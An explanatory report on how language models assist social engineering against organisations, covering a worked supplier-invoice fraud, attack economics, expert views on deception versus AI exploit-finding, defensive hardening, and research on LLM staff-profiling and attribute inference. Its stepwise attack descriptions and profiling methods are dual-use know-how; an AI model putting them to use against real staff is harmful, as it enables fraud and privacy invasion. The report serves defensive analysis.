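# AI-enabled social engineering against organisations: staff reconnaissance, merged data and technical hardening

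## How social engineering attacks on organisations work

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing or disclosing something that helps an attacker. In an attack on an organisation, that person is usually an employee, and the action is usually a routine part of their work, such as signing in to a website, resetting a colleague's account or paying a supplier. In an attack on software, the attacker exploits an error in a program without having to deceive anyone. Many intrusions combine the two methods.

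Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can look up an organisation's staff and write each of them a fluent, specific message. Security researchers disagree about how much this helps attackers, and about whether AI that finds software flaws helps them more. To judge this, readers need to know which tasks took up attackers' time before language models arrived.

### The main forms

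Phishing is the use of deceptive messages, usually emails, to obtain a click, a password or a payment. A typical phishing email goes to a million strangers and says that their mailbox is full and that they must sign in to keep it. Some official definitions are broader than others. The *phishing* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists several. The one from NIST's digital identity guidelines covers only luring the victim to a counterfeit sign-in site, where they reveal something that lets the attacker pose as them on the real site. The difference matters in practice because a defence against counterfeit sign-in sites does not protect against a false invoice.

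Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. For example, an attacker might email an engineer about the talk she gave last week, with an attachment labelled as the organiser's photos. The attacker has to collect facts about the target first, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues note when defining the term in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

A pretext is the invented story that makes a request seem legitimate. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional office to show how a pretext becomes more detailed as the attacker learns more. The first version of the message announces that the organisation is moving its scheduling workspace. The second greets Alex, an operations coordinator, by name and title. The third mentions the weekly staffing schedules that Alex arranges, and the fourth adds that a colleague, Taylor, thinks a records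 project may affect those schedules.

In voice phishing, an attacker phones an employee or sends a voice message, sometimes using a cloned voice. For example, a caller claims to be from the IT department and asks for the six-digit code that has just appeared on the employee's phone.

In business email compromise, the attacker impersonates an executive, a colleague or a supplier to redirect a payment or obtain data. For example, the attacker might email the payroll office in the managing director's name and ask for all employees' tax forms. The sender's address may be genuine. According to the FBI alert *Business Email Compromise* (2024), criminals often run the scam from a real mailbox they have taken over.

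### One attack from start to finish

Aldery Pumps, a company invented for this example, has 180 staff. Joan Petrie, a clerk in the finance office, pays its suppliers. One of them, Norrby Castings, bills Aldery about $40,000 a month. A two-person IT help desk manages passwords.

When choosing a target, the attacker looks for a firm that pays large invoices by bank transfer and has few people to check them. Aldery's size and trade suggest both. The attacker can't tell from outside the firm whether Joan will fall for a deception.

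*Reconnaissance* is the gathering of information on an organisation and its staff before an attack. None of the information in this case is secret: Norrby's website announces a three-year contract with Aldery, a job advertisement shows which accounting software Aldery uses, and Joan's page on a professional network mentions supplier payments.

The *pretext* is that Norrby has changed banks and the next invoice should be paid into the new account. The story is believable because most of it is true: the contract exists, an invoice is due, and companies do change banks.

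*Contact.* Joan receives an email from an address that differs from Norrby's by one letter. The next morning, someone claiming to be from Norrby's accounts department rings to ask whether she received it.

*The victim's action.* Joan updates the bank details on file and, ten days later, pays the invoice.

The money arrives in an account that the attacker's accomplice controls and is transferred out the same afternoon. Aldery learns of the loss three weeks later, when the real Norrby sends a reminder.

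Aldery had a safeguard of a kind, which Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and fraud, describes in the podcast *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. Firms separate the authority to move money from the custody of it, so that the person who sends a payment is not the person who decides to make it. McKenzie says fraudsters get around this by faking the authority and presenting it to the custodian. In the Aldery case, the attacker misused a supplier's ordinary right to say where its money should go.

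Security teams often use a different list of stages, the "cyberattack chain" of the defence company Lockheed Martin, which consists of reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's evaluation on these seven stages. They suit attacks that use malicious software, which the attacker must install on a machine and then control. Most of them don't apply to Joan's payment, because the attacker has nothing left to install once she has paid. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* has another list, which covers only the messages but includes a final phase missing from the Aldery story, in which attackers check which emails worked and improve them for the next company.

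### What the victim does

The attacker could have used the same research to ask Aldery's staff for something else. According to a joint advisory by the FBI (2025) and its partner agencies, members of Scattered Spider, a criminal group that specialises in social engineering, posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to share one-time codes. They also posed as employees and got help desks to reset a password and move the account's second sign-in step to a device they controlled. The same advisory, as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), lists calls in which the group talked employees into running commercial remote-access software. CyberMaterial summarises another of the group's tricks, which is to flood somebody's phone with sign-in prompts until they approve one.

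| Action | How it might happen at Aldery | What the attacker gains | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a password or code | Joan signs in on a copy of the company's email page | Her mailbox | A sign-in method that answers only to the genuine site |
| Approving a sign-in | An engineer taps "yes" on the twentieth prompt of the night | An open session in company systems | A sign-in method with no bare yes-or-no prompt |
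| Resetting an account | The help desk believes a caller who says she is Joan and has lost her phone | Joan's account, with Joan locked out | An identity check that researched facts cannot satisfy |
| Paying an invoice | Joan pays the "new" Norrby account | Money | A call to Norrby on the number already on file |
| Running a file | A salesman opens a "revised drawing" | Control of one computer | A rule that blocks unapproved programs |

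Several of the remedies in the last column are technical hardening, which means changing systems so that an attack fails even if a person is deceived or a flaw is found. This works well for the cases involving passwords and files, but it is hard to apply to the invoice, because Joan uses her own account and permissions to make a payment that the software can't distinguish from any other. Aldery's protection there is mostly procedural, in particular an out-of-band check, which means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. The channel must be separate because Joan would have reached the fraudster if she had rung the number in the fraudulent email.

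A mistake at the help desk can undo good security work elsewhere. Even if Aldery gives everyone a strong sign-in method, an attacker can sign in as Joan if the help desk registers the attacker's phone as hers.

### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Attackers have long had to choose between reaching many people crudely and reaching a few people well. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research compares two imaginary attackers, Carl and Klara. Carl's attacks are scalable: doubling the number of people he attacks adds little to his cost. Threatpost's news report on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of ten million phishing emails, which cost hardly more to send than five million. Klara's attacks are non-scalable. Each target takes her some effort, so doubling the number of targets doubles her cost.

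Either attacker's revenue is

N × Y × V

where N is the number of people attacked, Y the yield (the share who succumb) and V the average value taken from each victim. Profit is revenue minus cost. For Klara to match Carl on the same budget, her advantages in yield and value must together make up for his advantage in reach:

Y(Klara) / Y(Carl) ≥ [N(Carl) / N(Klara)] × [V(Carl) / V(Klara)]

Carl can reach far more people than Klara for the same money. Herley takes a documented spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800, and assumes that it only broke even. If Klara spends one hour per target at the minimum wage, $2,800 buys her 386 attempts, so Carl reaches about 900,000 people for each one of hers. If their victims are worth the same, Klara would need about 7% of her targets to buy to match the one sale in some 12 million emails that Herley cites for pharmaceutical spam. She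 could not match the four infections per million that he cites for fake greeting cards even if every target succumbed. In one experiment that Herley cites, personalisation raised success from 16% to 72%, but a 4.5-fold gain is far too small to close the gap.

Klara can compete with Carl by choosing richer victims. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people but her victims are worth 1,000 times as much, she needs a yield only ten times his. This works only if value is concentrated in a few targets and she can identify them. Wealth is concentrated in this way, with fewer than 2% of Americans having more than the average, so a targeted attacker leaves nearly everyone alone. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* therefore states in its abstract that "most users never experience most attacks". Companies suit Klara better than individuals do because they make large payments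 and publish a lot about themselves. Even so, a pump maker with 180 staff is a less attractive target than a bank.

Writing the message is only part of the attacker's work. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, lists three tasks for anyone who attacks for money: deciding whom to attack, succeeding, and turning access into cash. Choosing targets is hard. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and one attempt in 20 must be profitable, the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Turning access into cash depends on accomplices who will receive stolen money and pass it on, and Herley argues that their scarcity limits bank fraud more than any shortage of stolen passwords does.

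The article classes researched spear phishing as non-scalable, and notes that some scams begin as scalable and become non-scalable partway through. The "Nigerian prince" email goes out to millions at almost no cost, but the scammer must then spend hours persuading each person who replies. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats people who reply but never pay as the scammer's false positives. On that view, the absurd story helps the scammer because it puts off people who would otherwise have seen through the scam only after the scammer had spent time on them.

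### Why language models might remove the trade-off

Klara's disadvantage depends on people having to do the work for each target. Advanced spear phishing needs skilled people to identify valuable targets, research their contacts and write something plausible. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected the trade-off between scale and effectiveness to become "less acute" if AI did part of this work. Attackers might then not even need to speak the target's language.

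Language models can now do each of those jobs. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that automating research on victims would make spear phishing take little more time than generic phishing. The models can also carry on the conversation after the first reply, which Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, considered the real limit on scams. They readily improvise with confidence, which is a fault in most uses but helps in a scam.

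Herley's model suggests that cheap tailoring would first become worthwhile against organisations, which have more to fear from it than the average private email user. Tailoring the spam campaign above would have paid only if it added no more than a few thousandths of a cent to each message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that a model can draft a tailored email for under one cent, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of Klara's hour but still far too much for selling pills. With a $40,000 invoice, tailoring would be worth four cents a message if it turned just one more message in a million into a paid invoice.

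Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers used to target either one victim in depth or millions at once, and that language models may let them do both. The firms most exposed would be ones like Aldery, which were never worth an hour of an attacker's time. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) makes the same point about small and mid-sized companies, which automated campaigns can hit without anyone having singled them out. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that the total number of attacks will rise well above its old level as AI takes over work that skilled operators used to do.

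Model errors may hurt attackers more when the target is a workplace than Carlini and colleagues suggest. They argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the takings. But in a survey by Francia and colleagues, in which 180 working adults judged simulated phishing emails, wrong or vague details made people suspicious, and one suspicious employee can warn the whole office. Language models plainly reduce the labour in the second of Herley's three tasks and may help with the first, but they do not provide the accomplice whose bank account is needed for the third, which still runs through banks that are trying to block it.

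Uplift is the usual term for what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, where AI lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Uplift depends on the attacker's starting point as well as the tool, so *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), grades it separately for states, organised criminals and novices. In social engineering, the NCSC expected novices to gain most, "from low base". Uplift is easy to overstate. If a model wrote the email that fooled Joan, but a template from 2015 would have fooled her just as well, the attacker gained nothing from AI except perhaps a little time.

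## The main views on which attacks AI helps most

People who study AI and cyberattacks disagree about which attacks AI helps most. Some expect it to help most with attacks on people, because deception depends on language, which language models handle well. Others think it helps at least as much with attacks on software, because models can now find and exploit flaws that used to require a specialist. A third group doubts that the ranking matters much. They argue that attackers were already getting in with crude methods, and that an organisation with well-secured systems can withstand both better lures and faster exploits.

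Britain's NCSC has supplied arguments for all three positions at different times. In January 2024 it expected AI to help mainly with social engineering, in May 2025 it ranked finding software flaws first, and in late 2026 it was telling organisations to get basic security right. Models improved a great deal over that period, so the positions differ partly because they were formed at different times.

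### People are the more exposed side

In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (May 2024), Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath argue that a language model can automate every phase of phishing, from collecting targets onwards, because phishing consists almost entirely of reading and writing.

In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected that finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them would still depend on human experts, and that any gain from AI in this work would go to attackers who were already capable. For spear phishing, by contrast, publicly available models were already good enough that criminals had little need to build their own.

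The next premise is that tailored attacks have become cheap. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath report that fully automating a phishing attack cuts its cost by more than 95% without lowering its success rate. They conclude that a personalised attack will soon cost no more than a mass mailing.

People are also harder to fix than software. A vendor can write one update that fixes a flaw on every computer that installs it, but an organisation has to train each employee, including every new recruit. In the article's words, "the human brain cannot be patched or updated as easily". The authors think this makes deception a special case. In areas where the attacker doesn't target a person, such as spotting malicious network traffic, they expect AI to help both sides about equally. The NCSC added that AI would make it hard for everyone, however much they know about security, to tell whether an email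 or a password-reset request was genuine. If that is right, even the people who train staff will be fooled, so better training can't close the gap.

The last premise is that an attacker needs only one employee to comply, even if all the others refuse.

The claim about repair is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can put software between the email and the reader. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath tested this themselves by giving four language models 20 phishing emails and four legitimate ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 caught some subtle lures and occasionally did better than people, while other models missed obvious ones. When a model repeatedly rated the same email for malice from 0 to 100, its answers could range from 40 to 80. Asking directly whether anything looked suspicious more than doubled the chance of a correct detection. The researchers saw no significant rise in false alarms,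 but four legitimate emails are far too few to rule one out. Those models are now three years old, and an organisation can replace a model much faster than it can replace its employees. Phone calls and messages from a supplier's real mailbox are harder for a filter to catch.

The 2024 NCSC assessment also explicitly assumed that no major breakthrough in AI would occur within two years. It warned that such a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and exploits against unknown flaws.

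### Attacks on software gain as much or more

Sixteen months later, the agency's emphasis had moved to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities (flaws in a program or its configuration) and write exploits (code that uses those flaws to get in). The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says this is "highly likely" to be the "most significant AI cyber development". In NCSC assessments, "highly likely" stands for a set range of probability.

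The NCSC's wording identifies the most important development to expect, but does not imply that AI helps deception less. The same document lists social engineering among the things attackers were almost certainly already using AI for. The NCSC therefore did not withdraw its earlier judgement about deception, though it clearly no longer thought that the need for human expertise would hold back the other kind of attack for long.

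When a vendor releases a fix for a software flaw, it also alerts attackers, who race to exploit the flaw before customers install the fix. By 2025 the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. Skilled groups would also use AI to find zero-days, which are flaws with no fix available. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* that by May 2026 the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was warning of a "patch wave", in which so many flaws would be newly exposed that organisations would face a rush of urgent updates.

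Another argument, from scale, fits Herley's comparison of mass and targeted attackers. A pretext about Norrby's new bank account works on Joan Petrie and perhaps one of her colleagues, while an exploit for a widely used email server works on every company that runs the server and hasn't updated it. If AI reduces the work needed for both by the same factor, the exploit can still be used against more targets.

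The best evidence that models can do this work alone comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke through it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Eight months earlier, no publicly released model had finished a much easier AISI network.

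In 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The test does not quite refute that, because the network had no security team to notice the intrusion, and no cloud systems or real users. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

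Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that many commentators concentrate on AI-written exploits when the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the whole sequence of stages from reconnaissance to theft. It measures uplift (how much AI helps attackers) by speed, scale and depth, and its investigators found gains at every stage. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer token (a string of characters that works like a password) to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

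That case complicates the comparison between attacks on people and attacks on software. If AI speeds up everything that follows a break-in, it also makes a stolen password more valuable, however the attacker got it, so some of the benefit of AI's technical help goes to attackers who use deception. Anthropic says its cases are a selection of the most notable ones, so they show what attackers can do but are weak evidence of how often they do it.

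Real attacks had not caught up with the test results by autumn 2026 either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

### Hardening can contain both

The case for hardening starts with how attackers were already succeeding. The NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026 found that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen credentials and social engineering, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. Phishing was one of four starting points that together accounted for 88% of incidents at large organisations. The NCSC's earlier *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* likewise attributes most ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock or steal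 data and demand payment, to poor basic security rather than sophisticated technique. If crude deception was already enough, a lack of persuasiveness was not holding attackers back, and more polished deception changes less than one would expect.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, accepts that AI-assisted malware has become common and that complex social engineering succeeds more often, but still calls for "Refinement, not revolution" in defence. One reason is that attackers have mostly used AI to reproduce known techniques, so a defence that stops the old versions has a fair chance of stopping the new ones. When attackers used AI to develop malicious software, the technique typically had 55 known examples already, and fewer than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with one known example or none.

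A further premise is that a well-built system should not depend on nobody being fooled. The clearest example is phishing-resistant sign-in, such as passkeys and security keys, which uses a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site. If Joan follows a perfect lure to a perfect copy of her email page, she has no password to type and the key will not work, however well the lure is written. The NCSC recommended this kind of sign-in in December 2026, in the same post that responded to the AISI test. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC advised using passkeys wherever possible and some other second sign-in step elsewhere, taking unneeded systems off the internet, and patching the rest within hours.

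Finally, defenders start with an advantage because they own the network, can watch and change it, and decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. In its annual review, as quoted by Martin, the NCSC expects this "structural advantage" to last but adds that it "is not a given". The agency also said that the AISI result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

This argument applies much better to stolen passwords than to payments such as Joan's, which no passkey would have stopped. Some attackers also now deceive people on the genuine site. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that got in mainly by tricking people into authorising access through the cloud email provider's real sign-in process. A key that checks the site's address doesn't prevent this, because the address is genuine.

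Verizon's data are also older than the report's title implies. They run from October 2024 to November 2025, so they end before most of the advances that worry the NCSC, and Verizon acknowledges the growing impact of AI-assisted vulnerability research in 2026. Verizon applied the phrase "refinement, not revolution" to security as a whole, and did not test whether better lures defeat good defences.

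### The chance that at least one person clicks

A short formula puts numbers on the idea that one success is enough. Suppose that each of n employees receives a phishing email and that each clicks the link with probability p. One employee ignores it with probability 1 − p. If the employees decide independently, the chance that all of them ignore it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one clicks is

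1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses 4% for a mediocre lure and 10% for a better one. Both are illustrations, since measured click rates vary widely.

| Employees who receive the email (n) | At least one click, p = 0.04 | At least one click, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 27% |
| 20 | 56% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 100% |

Those who think people are the weak side can point to the bottom row. In a company of 100, somebody will almost certainly click on even the mediocre email. Training that halves the click rate to 2% only lowers the chance of at least one click to 87%, so an organisation is not safe if its security depends on nobody clicking.

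Supporters of technical hardening can cite the same row, where the better lure adds less than two percentage points because the worse one already almost always works. On these figures, AI adds little against a large staff, and the sensible response is to make clicks harmless.

Both readings hold only if any click will do, and often it won't. To redirect the Norrby payment, the attacker needs Joan or one of the few people with the same permissions. If there are three of them, the top row applies, and the better lure more than doubles the attacker's chances. It also produces more clicks in a large company, on average ten per hundred employees instead of four, and each extra click gives the attacker another account to search for something valuable. So better lures matter most in small firms and against particular people, where tailoring used to be too expensive.

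The independence assumption also matters, and it is doubtful because colleagues receive the same email on the same day, after the same training, and one who is suspicious may warn the rest. Suppose half of all lures fool no one because the story doesn't fit the company, and the other half fool 8% of recipients. The average click rate is still 4%, but the chance of at least one click among 100 employees falls from 98% to about 50%. A model that researches the company could reduce the number of stories that don't fit, which on this view would help an attacker more than slightly better prose.

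A click is also not a breach. Let q be the chance that a click leads to real harm. The chance of at least one harmful click is then

1 − (1 − pq)^n

If hardening cuts q to one in 100, a company of 100 faces a risk of about 4% from the mediocre lure and 9.5% from the better one. Both are far below 98%, and the reduction is much larger than training achieved by halving the click rate. But the better lure again more than doubles the risk. Lure quality, which hardly matters when nearly every campaign succeeds, therefore matters a good deal once most fail. The calculation assumes that harmful clicks are independent, but one badly configured system can expose every account at once.

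### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over how far costs will fall. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath claim both a 95% saving and a price equal to mass mailing, but these are very different. In Herley's example, $2,800 paid for either 386 targeted attempts by hand or 350 million spam emails. Cutting the cost of each targeted attempt by 95% would raise the number of attempts to about 7,700, but the spammer would still reach some 45,000 people for every one the targeted attacker reaches. At one cent per tailored email, roughly the upper limit in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, the same money would buy 280,000 emails and the ratio would drop to 1,250 to one.

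Attacks on software are also getting cheaper, but their cost is hard to compare with that of social engineering. A hundred tailored emails cost about a dollar and will probably produce a click, while the $168 in AISI's test paid for a complete attack on an undefended network. A fair comparison would have to include the cost of everything an attacker has to do after the click.

Researchers also disagree about whether merged data makes deception more successful. Merging data means deciding which records from different sources describe the same person and joining them, such as a leaked phone number and a page on a professional network. In 2024 the NCSC thought that a shortage of good data was the main obstacle to automating reconnaissance and social engineering at scale, and that each successful data theft would help to remove it. Attackers evidently think merging is worth the effort, since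 the Russian group in Anthropic's report combined hotel guest records with data from the guests' own devices to choose its next targets. But if crude emails already work, extra facts may add little to the click rate, and a wrong fact can give the attacker away. Merged data may instead help attackers find out who pays the invoices or answer the help desk's security questions, which an experiment that only counts clicks would not measure.

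How much AI helps an attack is easily confused with how well the attack works. Deception often succeeded before AI, which leaves less room for improvement. Most criminals used to be unable to break into a network, so AI could make a larger difference there, even if deception remained the more common way in.

One controlled experiment suggests that, until recently, AI gave novices little help with the technical side of attacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI and half without. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants, but most of the study's estimates were not statistically significant.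 Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

The trial included no deception tasks, so it gives no basis for ranking the two kinds of attack. It used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are well behind those that AISI tested, and half of the participants with AI had requests refused. It also measured how much a model helps a person, whereas AISI tested models working alone. If a criminal can hand the whole job to a model, the criminal's lack of skill may no longer matter.

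The last disagreement is about whether defences will spread fast enough. All sides accept that a well-run bank can install passkeys and patch quickly. In 2025 the NCSC warned of a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't, and it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. Verizon found that organisations completely fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. It also found that among outside suppliers whose cloud accounts had a missing or badly secured second sign-in step, only 23% had fixed every such account.

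Attackers may soon have better tools. KBY Technologies reports that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. The two main defences are phishing-resistant sign-in and patching. A company installs the first once and then maintains it, but it has to patch again for every new flaw, and AI is increasing the number of flaws. Aldery's two-person help desk could probably install phishing-resistant sign-in within a few months, but it would have to keep patching, and the NCSC now wants that done within hours.

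## How language models research a company's staff

To redirect a payment at Aldery Pumps, an attacker has to map the organisation to find out who can make the payment, then profile that person well enough to write a believable request. Both tasks are mainly reading, which a language model can do for between a few cents and a few dollars per person. Researchers have tested profiling closely since 2025, but they know much less about how well a model can map a company.

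### What companies and their staff publish

Most of the information used to research a company's staff is public for ordinary reasons. Firms list their sales staff so that customers can reach them, and engineers describe their projects so that employers can find them.

| Public source | Roles | Relationships | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Job titles and contact details | Who works in the same team | Opening hours |
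| Executive biographies | Who runs finance or IT | Former employers, seats on boards | Regular public duties |
| Job adverts | The duties of a post and the software it uses | The manager above the post | Shifts and month-end deadlines |
| Professional-network pages | Current duties and past jobs | Colleagues who comment or write recommendations | Job changes, trade fairs |
| Conference pages | Area of expertise | Fellow speakers and organisers | Where someone will be on a given day |
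| Personal social media | Usually little | Family and friends | Holidays, hobbies, daily habits |

University staff often leave a fuller record. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on whaling (phishing aimed at senior people), lists what a model can record about an academic from public pages. This includes grants, courses, invited talks, committee posts, social media accounts and usual communication channels, such as institutional email or a messaging service.

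How much employees expose depends partly on settings they may never have looked at. Casoria and Romano (2026) note in *Social-HUMINT* that Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, as are LinkedIn pages, though closer contacts see more on LinkedIn. Facebook shows posts only to friends by default. All five platforms forbid automated collection and try to detect it.

### From a name to a profile

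Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a system that starts with only a person's full name and main affiliation. The model writes search queries, rates the short extracts that come back, and opens only the pages that look relevant, new and likely to lead to more information. It picks out the passages about the target, checks again that they concern the right person, and then adds, corrects or deletes facts in the profile. Each round of searching builds on the last, so a result showing that someone studied computer science may lead to a search for code they have published. The model also draws conclusions that no single page contains.

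Every step can go wrong, starting with the search. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), models searched the web for people described in anonymised interviews. The models identified the person 91% of the time when the right name appeared in the search results, but even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. Someone researching Joan Petrie has an easier task because they already know her name.

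Searching for a person by name can return records about other people with the same name. *mimeo* (2026), which describes software that compiles an expert's public work, gives the example of a program that combines the records of an economist and a basketball coach without warning. Before it collects anything, the paper's software checks whether a name is ambiguous and, if so, either asks the user to choose a person or stops. Banks have a similar problem when they screen customers for bad press. According to *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026), older programs compared clues such as dates, topics and other names on the page, whereas the paper's system has a language model judge whether the page is about the customer.

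Models can also settle on a person too early. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which traces the mistakes of AI search agents, includes a case in which a model had to identify someone from a few biographical clues. It relied on an extract from a crossword-help site and named the wrong person. This kind of error does more damage than a single wrong date because everything the model collects afterwards is about somebody else.

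Extracting facts from a page is now the most reliable step. Casoria and Romano ran their system on the LinkedIn and Facebook pages of 14 cybersecurity professionals, who then checked the results. It reported 711 facts correctly, got 15 wrong and missed 25. This means 97.9% of the facts it reported were right (its precision), and it found 96.6% of the available facts (its recall). A conventional program that recognises names, places and dates found 536 of the facts but also reported 4,930 false ones. Of the system's 25 omissions, 20 were from the longest profile, where it recorded only 12 of the person's 28 certificates.

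Accuracy varies more for contact details. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that a system built by Kim and colleagues collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4%, which would hamper voice phishing more than email phishing.

A model can accurately copy a fact that is out of date. Despite the high precision, 29% of Casoria and Romano's participants complained of outdated content, and the same share complained of incorrect data. Chen and colleagues' system replaces an old fact when it finds a newer one, but this only helps if someone has published the newer one. A model cannot detect that Joan moved from supplier payments to payroll in March if she never updated her page.

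Chen and colleagues compared their system with human experts on 30 researchers who had agreed to take part.

| Who did the research | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| System using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| System using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| System using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

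The authors put the cost at under $3 a person. The models found far more facts than the experts did, but about 7 of Gemini's 96 were wrong, as were about 21 of GPT-4.1's 101. An attacker can't easily tell which ones are wrong. At Gemini's accuracy of about 93%, and if errors are independent, a message that uses two facts has an 86% chance of containing no errors, and one that uses five has a 70% chance. Francia and colleagues found that wrong details arouse suspicion, so attackers have a reason to use few facts.

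The researchers chose first authors of papers at a computer science conference as participants because academics leave a rich public record. There are probably far fewer than 96 facts to find about a clerk at a pump maker, and the search engine may return more pages about other people with her name than about her.

### How many posts are enough

A single email needs very little of this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* includes an analysis of how quickly a model runs out of new information about a person. The researchers drew 200 accounts at random from 10,000 public Instagram accounts and collected up to 20 recent posts from each, for a total of 3,268. GPT-4o described the pictures. The researchers then tracked three things as they added posts one at a time:

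- normalised entropy, a measure of how varied the content is, divided by its maximum possible value so that long and short posts are on the same scale
- the number of different kinds of named things, such as people, organisations and places
- the number of names that had not appeared in the person's earlier posts.

Entropy rose steeply over the first three posts and levelled off after the fifth. By the tenth, each further post added less than 0.01. People and organisations, the most common kinds of named entity, levelled off between the eighth and twelfth posts. The researchers concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts.

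The third measure never levelled off. Each post added about 0.6 new names on average, so a longer history would still yield a larger profile. Entropy also measures variety rather than usefulness, and one late post about a new job could be more useful to an attacker than the first ten. The finding is best treated as an estimate of how much a model needs to write one plausible email, and it comes from personal accounts rather than pages about work.

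Only one or two real details from the accounts, such as a musical hobby or a recent trip, carried over into each email, partly because the researchers' instructions tied each message to a single theme. The accounts contained eight or nine distinct named things on average, while the emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them invented.

An invented detail does an attacker little harm if the recipient can't tell it is false. An invented music festival may be as believable as a real one, but if a model invents an accounts manager at Norrby Castings, Joan may wonder why she has never heard of him.

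### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Attribute inference means working out personal facts from text that does not state them. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research, in which a blogger complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the series suggests that the blogger is in their late forties. Deleting names doesn't prevent this. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that software that removes a city's name may leave a landmark that identifies the city just as well.

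*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system in which several AI agents collect a pseudonymous user's public activity and infer personal information from it without a fixed list of questions. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85–92% of the attributes AutoProfiler extracted were correct.

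The inferences most useful for attacking a company are about people's work. Casoria and Romano's system estimated each participant's technical skill, security caution, writing tone and level of access within their organisation. Participants rated the inferences 4.73 out of 5 on average, and those about access 4.57. These ratings are weak evidence, because people readily accept general descriptions of themselves and participants did not rate a stranger's profile for comparison.

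A second test in the same study is more convincing. Participants answered 12 questions, each by ranking four options drawn from their profile, and the system tried to predict the ranking. It got the first choice right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers scored whole rankings with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of options:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

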